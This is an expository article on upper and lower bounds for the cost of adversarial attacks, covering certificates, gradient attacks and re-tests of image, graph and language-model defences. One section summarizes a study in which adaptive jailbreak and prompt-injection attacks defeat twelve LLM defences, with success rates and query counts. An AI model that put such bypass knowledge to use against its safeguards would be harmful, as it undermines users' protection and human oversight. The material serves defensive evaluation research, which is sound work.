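# Upper and lower bounds on the cost of adversarial attacks

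## What an attack-cost claim asserts

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system fail. An attacker may alter the pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, plant misleading examples in a model's training data (poisoning), or word a request so that a chatbot answers a question its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak). Nearly every system fails against an attacker with no limits, so researchers ask how much of a resource the attacker needs, such as the size of the change to the input or the number of planted examples, queries, hours or dollars. The attack cost is the smallest amount of a stated resource with which an attack in a stated class can succeed.

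For most systems of practical interest, nobody can compute that least amount, so the literature offers bounds on it instead. An upper bound is a cost at which some attack is known to succeed, so the true cost is no higher. A lower bound is a cost below which every attack in the class has been mathematically proved to fail. Everyday claims often blur the two. "An attacker needs 250 poisoned files" and "a jailbreak costs at least $14,000" are both worded as lower bounds, but each is one only if somebody has proved that no attack can succeed at lower cost, and even a careful experiment rarely proves that.

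### Adversarial examples and threat models

The best-studied attacks target an image classifier that has already been trained. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to make the system err. Formally, given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small budget ε, an input x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. The distance is usually a norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, with each pixel as one coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all of them. Researchers keep ε small because they assume that a small change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so a new label must be the classifier's mistake.

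A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and see, and what resources the attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label, one particular wrong label, or errors in one direction only. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse. Capabilities limit what the attacker can do. Without limits, an attacker could flip bits in the network's stored weights or swap the image for a different one, which would make any defence of the classifier meaningless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read some of the output.

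An attack cost is defined only for a given threat model. If the class of permitted attacks grows, the cost falls or stays the same, since every old attack is still available. An upper bound therefore still holds when the class grows, and a lower bound still holds when it shrinks. A proof against white-box attackers also covers black-box attackers, but a proof that covers small pixel changes does not cover rotating the picture. Attacks must also match the threat model of the defence they are meant to break. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues consider an adversarial example built under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 to be useful research but not a break of that defence.

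### Two claims and a list of failures

Written out in full, the two bounds differ in their quantifier:

- Upper bound U: *some* attack in the class costs at most U and succeeds.
- Lower bound L: *every* attack in the class that costs less than L fails.

A single working attack establishes the upper bound, and anyone with access to the system can check it by rerunning the attack. The lower bound requires a proof because it covers a vast set of attacks, most of which nobody has thought of. A certificate is such a proof for a given input and model, and the certified radius is the size of change up to which it guarantees an unchanged prediction. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate holds only for the input it was computed for, so each new image needs its own.

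The upper and lower bounds limit the same number from opposite sides. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves that the largest radius within which no change alters the label equals the smallest radius at which some change does. That radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the correct label ties with its closest rival. Computing it is NP-complete in general for networks built from the common "relu" unit, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) notes, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

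"The attacks we tried failed" covers only the attacks tried, which are always fewer than those in the class, so it is neither of the two claims. An attack can fail because there was no adversarial example to find or because it was too weak to find one. Failure alone does not show which explanation is right, so *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test to distinguish them. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. They call robustness a "negative goal", which a defender reaches only by showing that no attack works.

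Failed attempts can establish a lower bound when the analyst knows something about the shape of the region a detector flags. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies an attacker who sends inputs to a detector, such as a spam filter, and sees only whether it flags them. Suppose the flagged region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two flagged inputs contains only flagged inputs. The attacker starts from a flagged message described by D numbers and tries raising and lowering each number by C, one at a time, for a total of 2D attempts. If the filter flags all of them, convexity implies that it also flags everything in between, so no change with an ℓ1 size below C can evade it. Without convexity, the same 2D failures rule out only the 2D messages tried.

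### A linear classifier, where the bounds meet

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the score w·x + b. Its attack cost has a closed form, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use as the building block of an attack on deep networks:

cost = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

The attack cost is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the cost is 20/5 = 4.

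The upper bound comes from an attack. Moving x by (−2.4, −3.2), a step of length 4 straight toward the boundary, reaches (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly 0. A slightly longer step in the same direction flips the label, which is why DeepFool lengthens the sum of its steps by 2%. The lower bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a step of length r changes the score by at most 5r. Any step shorter than 4 therefore changes the score by less than 20 and leaves it positive. The inequality holds for steps in all directions, including those no attacker has tried.

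If the threat model limits the change to each coordinate instead, the formula divides by the sum of the absolute weights, and the cost is 20/7, or about 2.86. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows that the corresponding bound is again tight for linear classifiers, because the attacker reaches it by moving every coordinate by its full allowance in the harmful direction. The same classifier and input therefore have a cost of 4 in ℓ2 and 2.86 in ℓ∞. An upper bound in ℓ2 can't be meaningfully compared with a lower bound in ℓ∞ until both are converted to the same norm.

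### A small network, where they do not

Deep networks bend their inputs between layers, most often with the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a toy network on a single number x whose margin, the lead of the correct label over its rival, is

m(x) = 1 − [relu(x) + relu(−x)].

An attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. For any x, at most one of the two relu terms is non-zero, so their sum is |x| and the margin is 1 − |x|. The true attack cost from x = 0 is 1.

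An analyst who does not spot the simplification might turn to interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network by a range and passes the ranges on from layer to layer. It is the simplest of the relaxations, methods that prove a property of a network by analysing a cruder object that contains all its possible outputs. Under the rules that Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, set out, the calculation runs as follows:

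1. The attacker may move x by up to r, so x lies in [−r, r], and so does −x.
2. Then relu(x) lies in [0, r], and relu(−x) lies in [0, r].
3. Their sum lies in [0, 2r].
4. The margin lies in [1 − 2r, 1], and the analyst can guarantee that it is positive only if r is below 0.5.

The certificate is correct, since no change smaller than 0.5 succeeds, but it is only half the true cost. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x. It therefore allows the sum to reach 2r, which would require x to equal r and −r at once. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the simplest example of this dependency problem. For x in [0, 1], interval subtraction gives the range [−1, 1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0.

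Suppose an attacker tries changes in multiples of 0.8. At 0.8 the margin is 0.2 and the label stays the same. At 1.6 the margin is −0.6 and the attack succeeds, which gives an upper bound of 1.6. The gap ratio is the upper bound divided by the lower bound for the same system, resource and threat model, which here is 1.6 / 0.5 = 3.2. Because the true cost is known to be 1 in this example, the ratio can be split into two factors. The proof is loose by a factor of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the attack by a factor of 1.6 / 1 = 1.6.

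The figures 0.5 and 1.6 alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the proof and how much from the attack. A ratio of 3.2 is consistent with a perfect proof and a poor attack (true cost 0.5), a perfect attack and a poor proof (true cost 1.6), and everything in between. More work on either side can narrow the range. An attacker who tries multiples of 0.1 succeeds at 1.1. An analyst who treats positive and negative x separately finds that one relu term is exactly 0 in each half, and certifies every radius below 1.

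Nelson and colleagues call the same quantity the multiplicative gap, and show how fast it would shrink if one could determine, for any cost between the two bounds, whether an attack of that cost exists. They test the geometric mean of the bounds, which becomes the new upper bound if an attack exists at that cost and the new lower bound if none does. Each test reduces the gap to its square root, so four tests bring a gap of 3.2 below 1.1. These tests are hard to carry out on real networks because a failed attack at the midpoint does not prove that no attack of that cost exists.

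Both kinds of looseness occur outside toy examples. Mirman and colleagues exhibit a small network that is robust on three ranges of input, although interval arithmetic cannot prove it. On the attack side, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the older fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a direction given by the network's gradient. For a small digit classifier, the older method needed an average change of 1.0 times the size of the image, and DeepFool needed 0.2. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network, the figures were 0.047 and 0.0019, a factor of about 25. Some of that difference arises because the older method used a single step size for the whole data set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Even so, its figures were far above the smallest change needed. DeepFool's figures are also upper bounds, since the algorithm is greedy and Moosavi-Dezfooli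 and colleagues do not claim that it finds the minimum.

### The size of an attack and the search for it

The costs in these examples measure the size of an attack that suffices, such as the number of poisoned files. The search cost is the effort of finding the attack, such as the hours or dollars a tester spends hunting for a jailbreak, and the two can differ greatly. The search only has to be done once, because after one person has written the prompt, others can paste it with almost no effort or expense.

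A very small change may be very hard to find. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who makes a million random draws has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure and will most likely conclude that the system is sound. An attacker who can use the model's gradients may find a failure directly.

Nelson and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an attacker facing one of their convex detectors needs at least α^((D−2)/2) queries to guarantee a change within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest ℓ2 change that evades detection, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1). For a 28 by 28 image, D is 784, the number of pixels. If the attacker accepts a factor of 2 (ε = 1, α = 4/3) and the starting gap ratio exceeds 2, this lower bound is about 7 × 10⁴⁸ queries. If the change is measured in ℓ1 instead, a number of queries that grows only polynomially with D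 is enough.

A large search cost of this kind gives only limited protection. The theorem concerns a searcher who wants a guarantee of finding a near-minimal change against the worst detector in the family. An attacker could still succeed by luck after a few tries, settle for a change five times larger than necessary, or copy an attack that another person found. A certificate on size does rule out lucky guesses within the certified radius, because no successful attack exists there.

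### When the headline is accuracy or loss

Many papers fix a budget ε and report robust accuracy instead of a cost. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that budget. Other papers report the worst-case error rate or the worst-case loss, which is the penalty that the network is trained to reduce. An upper bound on one of these quantities can imply a lower bound on another.

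| Reported quantity | A working attack gives | A certificate gives |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Robust accuracy at a fixed budget | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Worst-case error or loss at a fixed budget | a lower bound | an upper bound |

Attacks give upper bounds on cost and accuracy, which rise with robustness, and lower bounds on error and loss, which fall with it. The phrase "lower bound" alone can therefore refer to a proof in one paper and an experiment in another. Raghunathan and colleagues criticise adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, for minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. When the attack is weak, that bound is too low, and training tends to produce networks that resist that attack without being robust.

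"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" presents a classifier of handwritten digits that errs on 4.2% of unaltered test images, and proves that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget) can push the error above 35%. This certificate is an upper bound on error and, equivalently, a lower bound of 65% on robust accuracy. The 4.2% is a lower bound on the worst-case error, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. The worst-case error on the test set is therefore between 4.2% and 35%, and any attack that causes an error above 4.2% would raise the lower bound.

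At a fixed budget, the uncertainty comes from undecided inputs, which have neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right, certificates cover 60 of them, and an attack breaks 25. Robust accuracy on those images is between 60% and 75%, and 15 images are undecided. Entesari and colleagues call this undecided share the certification gap. The gap ratio instead compares two costs, so a classifier could have a large gap ratio on every image and still have no undecided images at a particular ε, if all the certified radii were above ε.

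Stronger attacks narrow the range between the bounds by lowering the upper one. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) re-tested seven popular defences for networks that classify linked items, such as papers joined by citations, using adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. None of the seven was as robust as its inventors had reported. The earlier accuracy figures were upper bounds from weak attacks, but readers had taken them for measurements.

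### Three meanings of "matching"

Theorists often write that two bounds match or that a bound is tight. Some bounds are exact for the model in question, as with the linear classifier. The attack and the proof then give the same number, so neither bound can be improved.

A bound can also be tight over all models that share the measured facts. Take a classifier that decides by the sign of tanh(x), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. At x = 2 the score is 0.964 and the true cost is 2. Suppose an analyst knows only this score and that the curve's slope never exceeds 1. The score then cannot reach zero in fewer than 0.964 units, so 0.964 is a certified radius. Those two facts cannot give a larger radius, because a straight line with slope 1 fits both and reaches zero after 0.964 units. For the tanh curve, however, this radius is less than half the true cost. Entesari and colleagues use a finer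 fact, the steepest average slope between the given point and any other point. For tanh at x = 2 that slope is below 0.582, which raises the certified radius for the same curve to about 1.66. Certificates from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote of a classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of an input, can be tight in the same sense, even though the classifier at hand may be harder to attack than they guarantee.

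The loosest usage counts bounds as matching if they agree up to a constant factor. Three symbols express it, with n standing for the scale of the problem, such as the number of pixels or training examples:

- f(n) is O(g(n)) if f(n) ≤ K·g(n) for some constant K and all sufficiently large n.
- f(n) is Ω(g(n)) if f(n) ≥ k·g(n) for some constant k above zero and all sufficiently large n.
- f(n) is Θ(g(n)) if both hold.

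Asymptotic notation describes how a cost grows but omits constant factors. Suppose any attack provably costs at least n dollars, and a known attack costs 10n dollars for every n. The minimum cost is then Θ(n), and the bounds match asymptotically. At n = 1,000, the minimum cost is between $1,000 and $10,000, so a defender who expects attackers with $5,000 to spend does not know whether they can succeed. The defender does know that doubling n doubles both ends of the range. A Θ(n) result cannot be converted to dollars until someone works out the constants.

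Asymptotic notation can hide logarithmic factors as well as constants. When the region that the detector lets through is convex, Nelson and colleagues give a search algorithm that needs O*(D⁵) queries, where the asterisk marks the omitted logarithmic factors. They count it as efficient because the number of queries is polynomial in D. For D = 784, D⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, before including the constant and the logarithms. This upper bound does not rule out a better algorithm that needs far fewer queries.

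## Running attacks: how far upper bounds have fallen

No simple formula gives the smallest harmful change to the input of a deep network, so an attacker has to search for that change. Most searches on images follow the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as each pixel changes. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient.

### From a search to a bound

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes a budget ε and looks for a wrong label within it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure, which for an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows:

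1. Choose a loss L that is large when the classifier errs, and start at a random point within ε of the image.
2. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L)).
3. The projection, Proj, pulls any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit.
4. Repeat, often for hundreds of steps.

For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives x = (3, 4) a score of 20. Each step of size 1 lowers both coordinates by 1 and the score by 7, so if the search starts at x, the score falls to 13, 6 and then −1. With ε = 3, the attack therefore succeeds at the third step, and the attack cost is at most 3. With ε = 2.5, the projection cuts the third step in half, so the score stays at 2.5 and the attack fails.

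A binary search over the budget tightens the bound. The attack fails at 2.75, the midpoint between 2.5 and 3, where the score is 0.75. It succeeds at the next midpoint, 2.875, where the score is −0.125. The upper bound is now 2.875, and the true cost is 20/7, or about 2.857. Because this classifier is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and no better direction exists, so the failure at 2.75 proves that the true cost is higher. A failed attack on a deep network would not prove this, so the search would give only an upper bound.

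Instead of using a fixed budget, minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. DeepFool is one such attack. Another, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where y is the correct label and λ is the weight on distance. Raising λ favours smaller changes over errors. A binary search over λ looks for the smallest change that still causes an error. This gives a distance for each image, and together the distances give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε.

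### Why better optimisation can only lower the figure

The upper bound for an image is the size of the smallest successful change that any attack has found so far. As long as the model, the image and the threat model stay the same, a new attack can lower this bound but can't raise it.

The same logic applies to robust accuracy if the tester combines attacks image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends. Suppose two attacks each break 40 images out of 100, with 20 in common. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they break 60 images and leave 40%.

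Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, attacked ten published models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). A modest change to one gradient attack, aiming for particular wrong labels instead of any wrong label, lowered measured accuracy by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Croce and Hein bundled four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

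### Image defences, 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The papers presenting these defences all claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so a search that followed it missed nearby adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

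One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced the accuracy to zero. They argue that defenders should not rely on limits to an attacker's computation: if two models fail at the same change size, one is not more robust just because finding the change takes ten seconds instead of one. A defence that relies on such limits increases the computation needed to find a successful change, but not the size of that change.

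Defenders responded by testing more. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen recent defences, chosen from the top conferences to illustrate different ideas, they substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. They needed no new tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

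More computing time was not always enough to break a defence. k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately destroys the gradient, was originally tested with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard attack for 400 steps, but it still made no reliable progress. They then used a differently designed attack, which reduced the accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

| Defence | First reported | After re-test | Re-tested by |
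|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes pixel values) with adversarial training | 80% accuracy | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image first) | 46% accuracy | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% accuracy | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
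| "The Odds are Odd" (detects attacked images) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |

All the rows use an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Two of the defences included adversarial training but ended up with lower accuracy than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this can happen when the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples, because the model then does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

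### Graph networks

The re-evaluation of seven defences for graph networks followed the same pattern, and its design rules out the possibility that the testers picked easy targets. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to cover the range. They reported on all seven, and where a defence's original settings performed poorly, they retuned them to strengthen it.

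The study's main measure, which summarises accuracy over a range of budgets for adding or removing links in the graph, fell by 40% on average when adaptive attacks replaced the usual ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than a network with no defence. The worst, SVD-GCN, fell below 24% accuracy on one citation data set after an attacker changed 2% of the links. Two others, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. A first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for SVD-GCN.

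### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of re-test to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in a web page, message or file to make a model that reads it act against its user. Designers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks run with little compute, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

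The twelve defences fall into four types:

- Prompting defences add protective text to the model's input. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against RPO, an automatically optimised protective prompt, the rate reached 98%.
- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign went from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers went to 100%, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.
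- Filters are separate detectors that flag suspicious text. Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor fell at rates of 90% or more with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and PIGuard at 71%.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. Data Sentinel had reported almost no missed attacks, yet the attackers redirected the model to their own task with over 80% accuracy, about what they would get without the defence. MELON fell in 76% of cases to an attacker who did not know how it worked and in 95% to one who did.

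Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they followed each designer's own test procedure and the procedures differ. A cleaner comparison comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles office and travel tasks with tools such as email. There they ran a fixed attack template and an automated search on the same 80 scenarios:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: template | GPT-5 Mini: search |
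|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the template never worked, with or without a defence, so a test with the template alone would have made every defence look perfect. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of the scenarios, partly because it could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and needed only one success. PIGuard, the strongest filter in the table, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

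In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries was 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, 46 with PIGuard, and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians exclude every scenario in which the search failed after 800 queries. Those measurements are censored, meaning that the search would have needed more than 800 queries but it is not known how many more, and excluding them makes the typical search look shorter than it was. The failures also do not establish that an attack needs more than 800 queries, because human testers succeeded where the search had failed.

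The human testers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. Pooling the participants favors the humans, since up to 500 people tried a scenario and the search ran only once. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would help the search considerably.

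Most individual submissions in the competition failed. In the challenge with Prompt Sandwiching, about 0.2% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini (at its medium reasoning setting) worked, and the rate was the same without the defence. At that rate an attacker can expect one success in about 500 tries. A defence can thus look nearly perfect to someone who counts attempts and still fail against a crowd. (Human testing of safeguards on deployed products raises further questions of cost, which belong with the hours and dollars that such tests report.)

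Nasr and colleagues left "plan-then-execute" defences out of the test because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems decide which actions to take before the model reads any untrusted text, so planted text cannot add an action to the plan. Because this guarantee comes from the design, it covers attacks nobody has tried, unlike a low success rate on a benchmark. It applies only to tasks whose steps the system can fix in advance, and the design noticeably reduces what the agent can do.

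### What past falls predict

The original accuracy figures for the image defences, like those for the graph defences, were valid upper bounds on robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All was indeed no higher than 50.0%, but readers mistook that figure for a lower bound. With language models, readers mistook a 2% attack success rate for an upper bound, when it was only a lower bound on the success attackers could achieve.

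Across the four re-evaluations, 39 of 41 defences lost a substantial part of their reported robustness. The 41 are not a random sample of all defences, so this proportion is not a base rate for discounting every new claim. Athalye and colleagues left out two papers with proofs. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded adversarial training, and say that Tramèr and colleagues did so too. The record is good evidence about a new defence of the same kinds, if its designers have tested it about as hard as their predecessors tested theirs. It is much weaker evidence about a defence that has survived years of outside attacks or has a proof of robustness.

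These falls in accuracy also do not translate directly into attack costs. When accuracy at 8/255 drops from 50.0% to 0.16%, we learn that about half of the test images, which earlier attacks had failed to break, have an attack cost of at most 8/255. Finding out whether the cost for a given image is 7/255 or 1/255 requires a minimum-norm attack or a search over budgets. Once accuracy at one budget is near zero, it no longer reflects further improvements in attacks.

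### The durability of adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record of falling accuracy. It was one of two defences in 2018 whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not push below what the designers had claimed. Their attacks left the version by Madry and colleagues with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two years later, the strongest single attack that Croce and Hein list for that defence left 44.28%, a drop of about 3 points, compared with the 50 points that k-Winners-Take-All lost at nearly the same budget. Athalye and colleagues also found no sign that adversarial training works by spoiling the gradient. Their attacks succeeded on many images and failed on the rest, as one would expect if the model had become harder to fool.

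Later models score well above 47%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published from 2018 to 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The highest is 75.28%, for a model that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the mean is 46.69% at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

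The robustness of these models comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, the CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.59 points less accurate on such images than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust one is 5.9 points behind the best conventional classifier.

The leaderboard figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. A score of 75.28% means that the model misclassifies about a quarter of the test images, either without an attack or under AutoAttack, and that AutoAttack's four fixed attacks failed on the rest. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also shows a "best known" accuracy next to the AutoAttack score, which a stronger attack could lower. The record of adversarial training makes a collapse to zero unlikely, just as years of failed attempts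 to break a cipher make it more credible, but that record does not establish a lower bound.

Its protection is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues point out that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to large models. Three language-model defences that train on attack examples, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, all failed. Nasr and colleagues compare them to early image defences that trained on weak or precomputed attacks. In their reading of the image literature, meaningful robustness has come only from training that searches for new attacks against the model as it learns, and only for the kinds of attack included in that search.

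## Proofs and exact solvers for a fixed network

A proof can establish a lower bound on attack cost for a network with fixed weights, whereas the track record of adversarial training does not. Relaxations, the simplest of which is interval arithmetic, are fast but may certify a radius smaller than the true attack cost. Exact solvers find the true cost by analysing the network itself, but they may not finish.

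In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call relaxations incomplete verifiers and exact solvers complete verifiers. A complete verifier eventually returns either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input, while an incomplete one may leave an input undecided however long it runs. Under a time limit, complete verifiers also leave some inputs undecided.

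### A certificate step by step

Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced, is a relaxation simple enough to run by hand. It bounds each neuron's output by straight lines instead of fixed numbers, and so keeps some of the dependencies that interval arithmetic loses. Consider a toy network with two inputs, x and y, and the margin

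m(x, y) = 1 − [relu(x + y) + relu(x − y)].

The input is (0, 0), and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to r. Fast-Lin then works as follows:

1. Bound what enters each neuron. Both x + y and x − y lie between l = −2r and u = 2r.
2. Find the neurons that need approximating. If l ≥ 0, relu passes its input on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Such neurons are stable, and since they are already linear they add no error. Both neurons here are unstable, because their ranges extend to both sides of zero.
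3. Trap each unstable relu between two parallel lines, u/(u − l) · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l). Here the slope is ½, so ½z ≤ relu(z) ≤ ½(z + 2r).
4. Pick a line by the sign of the weight. The margin subtracts both outputs, so its worst case uses the upper lines: m ≥ 1 − ½(x + y + 2r) − ½(x − y + 2r) = 1 − x − 2r. The y terms cancel.
5. Minimise over the allowed changes. The worst choice is x = r, which gives m ≥ 1 − 3r.
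6. Search for the largest r at which this bound stays positive. It is −0.5 at r = 0.5, 0.25 at r = 0.25, −0.125 at r = 0.375 and 0.0625 at r = 0.3125, and the search closes in on 1/3.

In a deeper network, steps 1 to 5 give the input ranges of the second layer, then of the third, and so on to the margin. Step 5 uses the known minimum of a linear function over a norm ball, so it never needs an optimisation program. With an ℓ∞ budget, the function drops by at most r times the sum of its absolute coefficients. Each layer therefore takes about as much computation as the matrix multiplications the network performs to classify an image. With more than two labels, the analyst repeats the calculation for every rival label and keeps the smallest radius.

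The true cost in this example is 0.5, since the two relu terms sum to at most 2r, which they reach at x = r, y = 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by 2r separately, so it certifies only 0.25, less than Fast-Lin's 0.333. On the earlier toy network with margin 1 − |x|, interval arithmetic certified half the true cost, while Fast-Lin certifies all of it because the input cancels completely there.

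### Where the slack enters

The upper line meets the relu curve at the two ends of the range and lies above it between them. At x = r, y = 0, both neurons receive r and output r, but the lines allow each of them 1.5r. The extra 0.5r per neuron accounts for the whole difference between 2r and 3r. No upper line can be tighter, because any lower one would fall below the curve somewhere in the range.

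*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces the looseness of such methods to a few causes. Every unstable neuron adds some error. The method also relaxes each neuron over its own range, separately from its neighbours. In the toy network, both neurons could receive 2r at once only if x were 2r, which the attacker can't reach. The ranges for later layers also depend on the already loosened ranges of earlier ones, so errors compound with depth.

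The gap between attack distances and certified radii grew with depth in Weng and colleagues' measurements on classifiers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 1,024 neurons per layer. The average attack distance divided by the average Fast-Lin radius was 4.2 for two layers, 6.7 for three and 15.8 for four. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 21. Nobody knows the true minimum attack distances for these networks, so part of the growth could come from the attacks. But on the digit networks the attack distances changed little (0.129, 0.148 and 0.130) while the certified radius fell from 0.031 to 0.008. The simplest explanation is that approximation errors in the proof compound with depth.

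Older methods certified much smaller radii. One such method bounds how much each layer can stretch a change and multiplies the bounds, ignoring which neurons are active near the image. For the three-layer digit network, it certifies a radius of 0.00007, compared with 0.022 for Fast-Lin.

### The convex relaxation barrier

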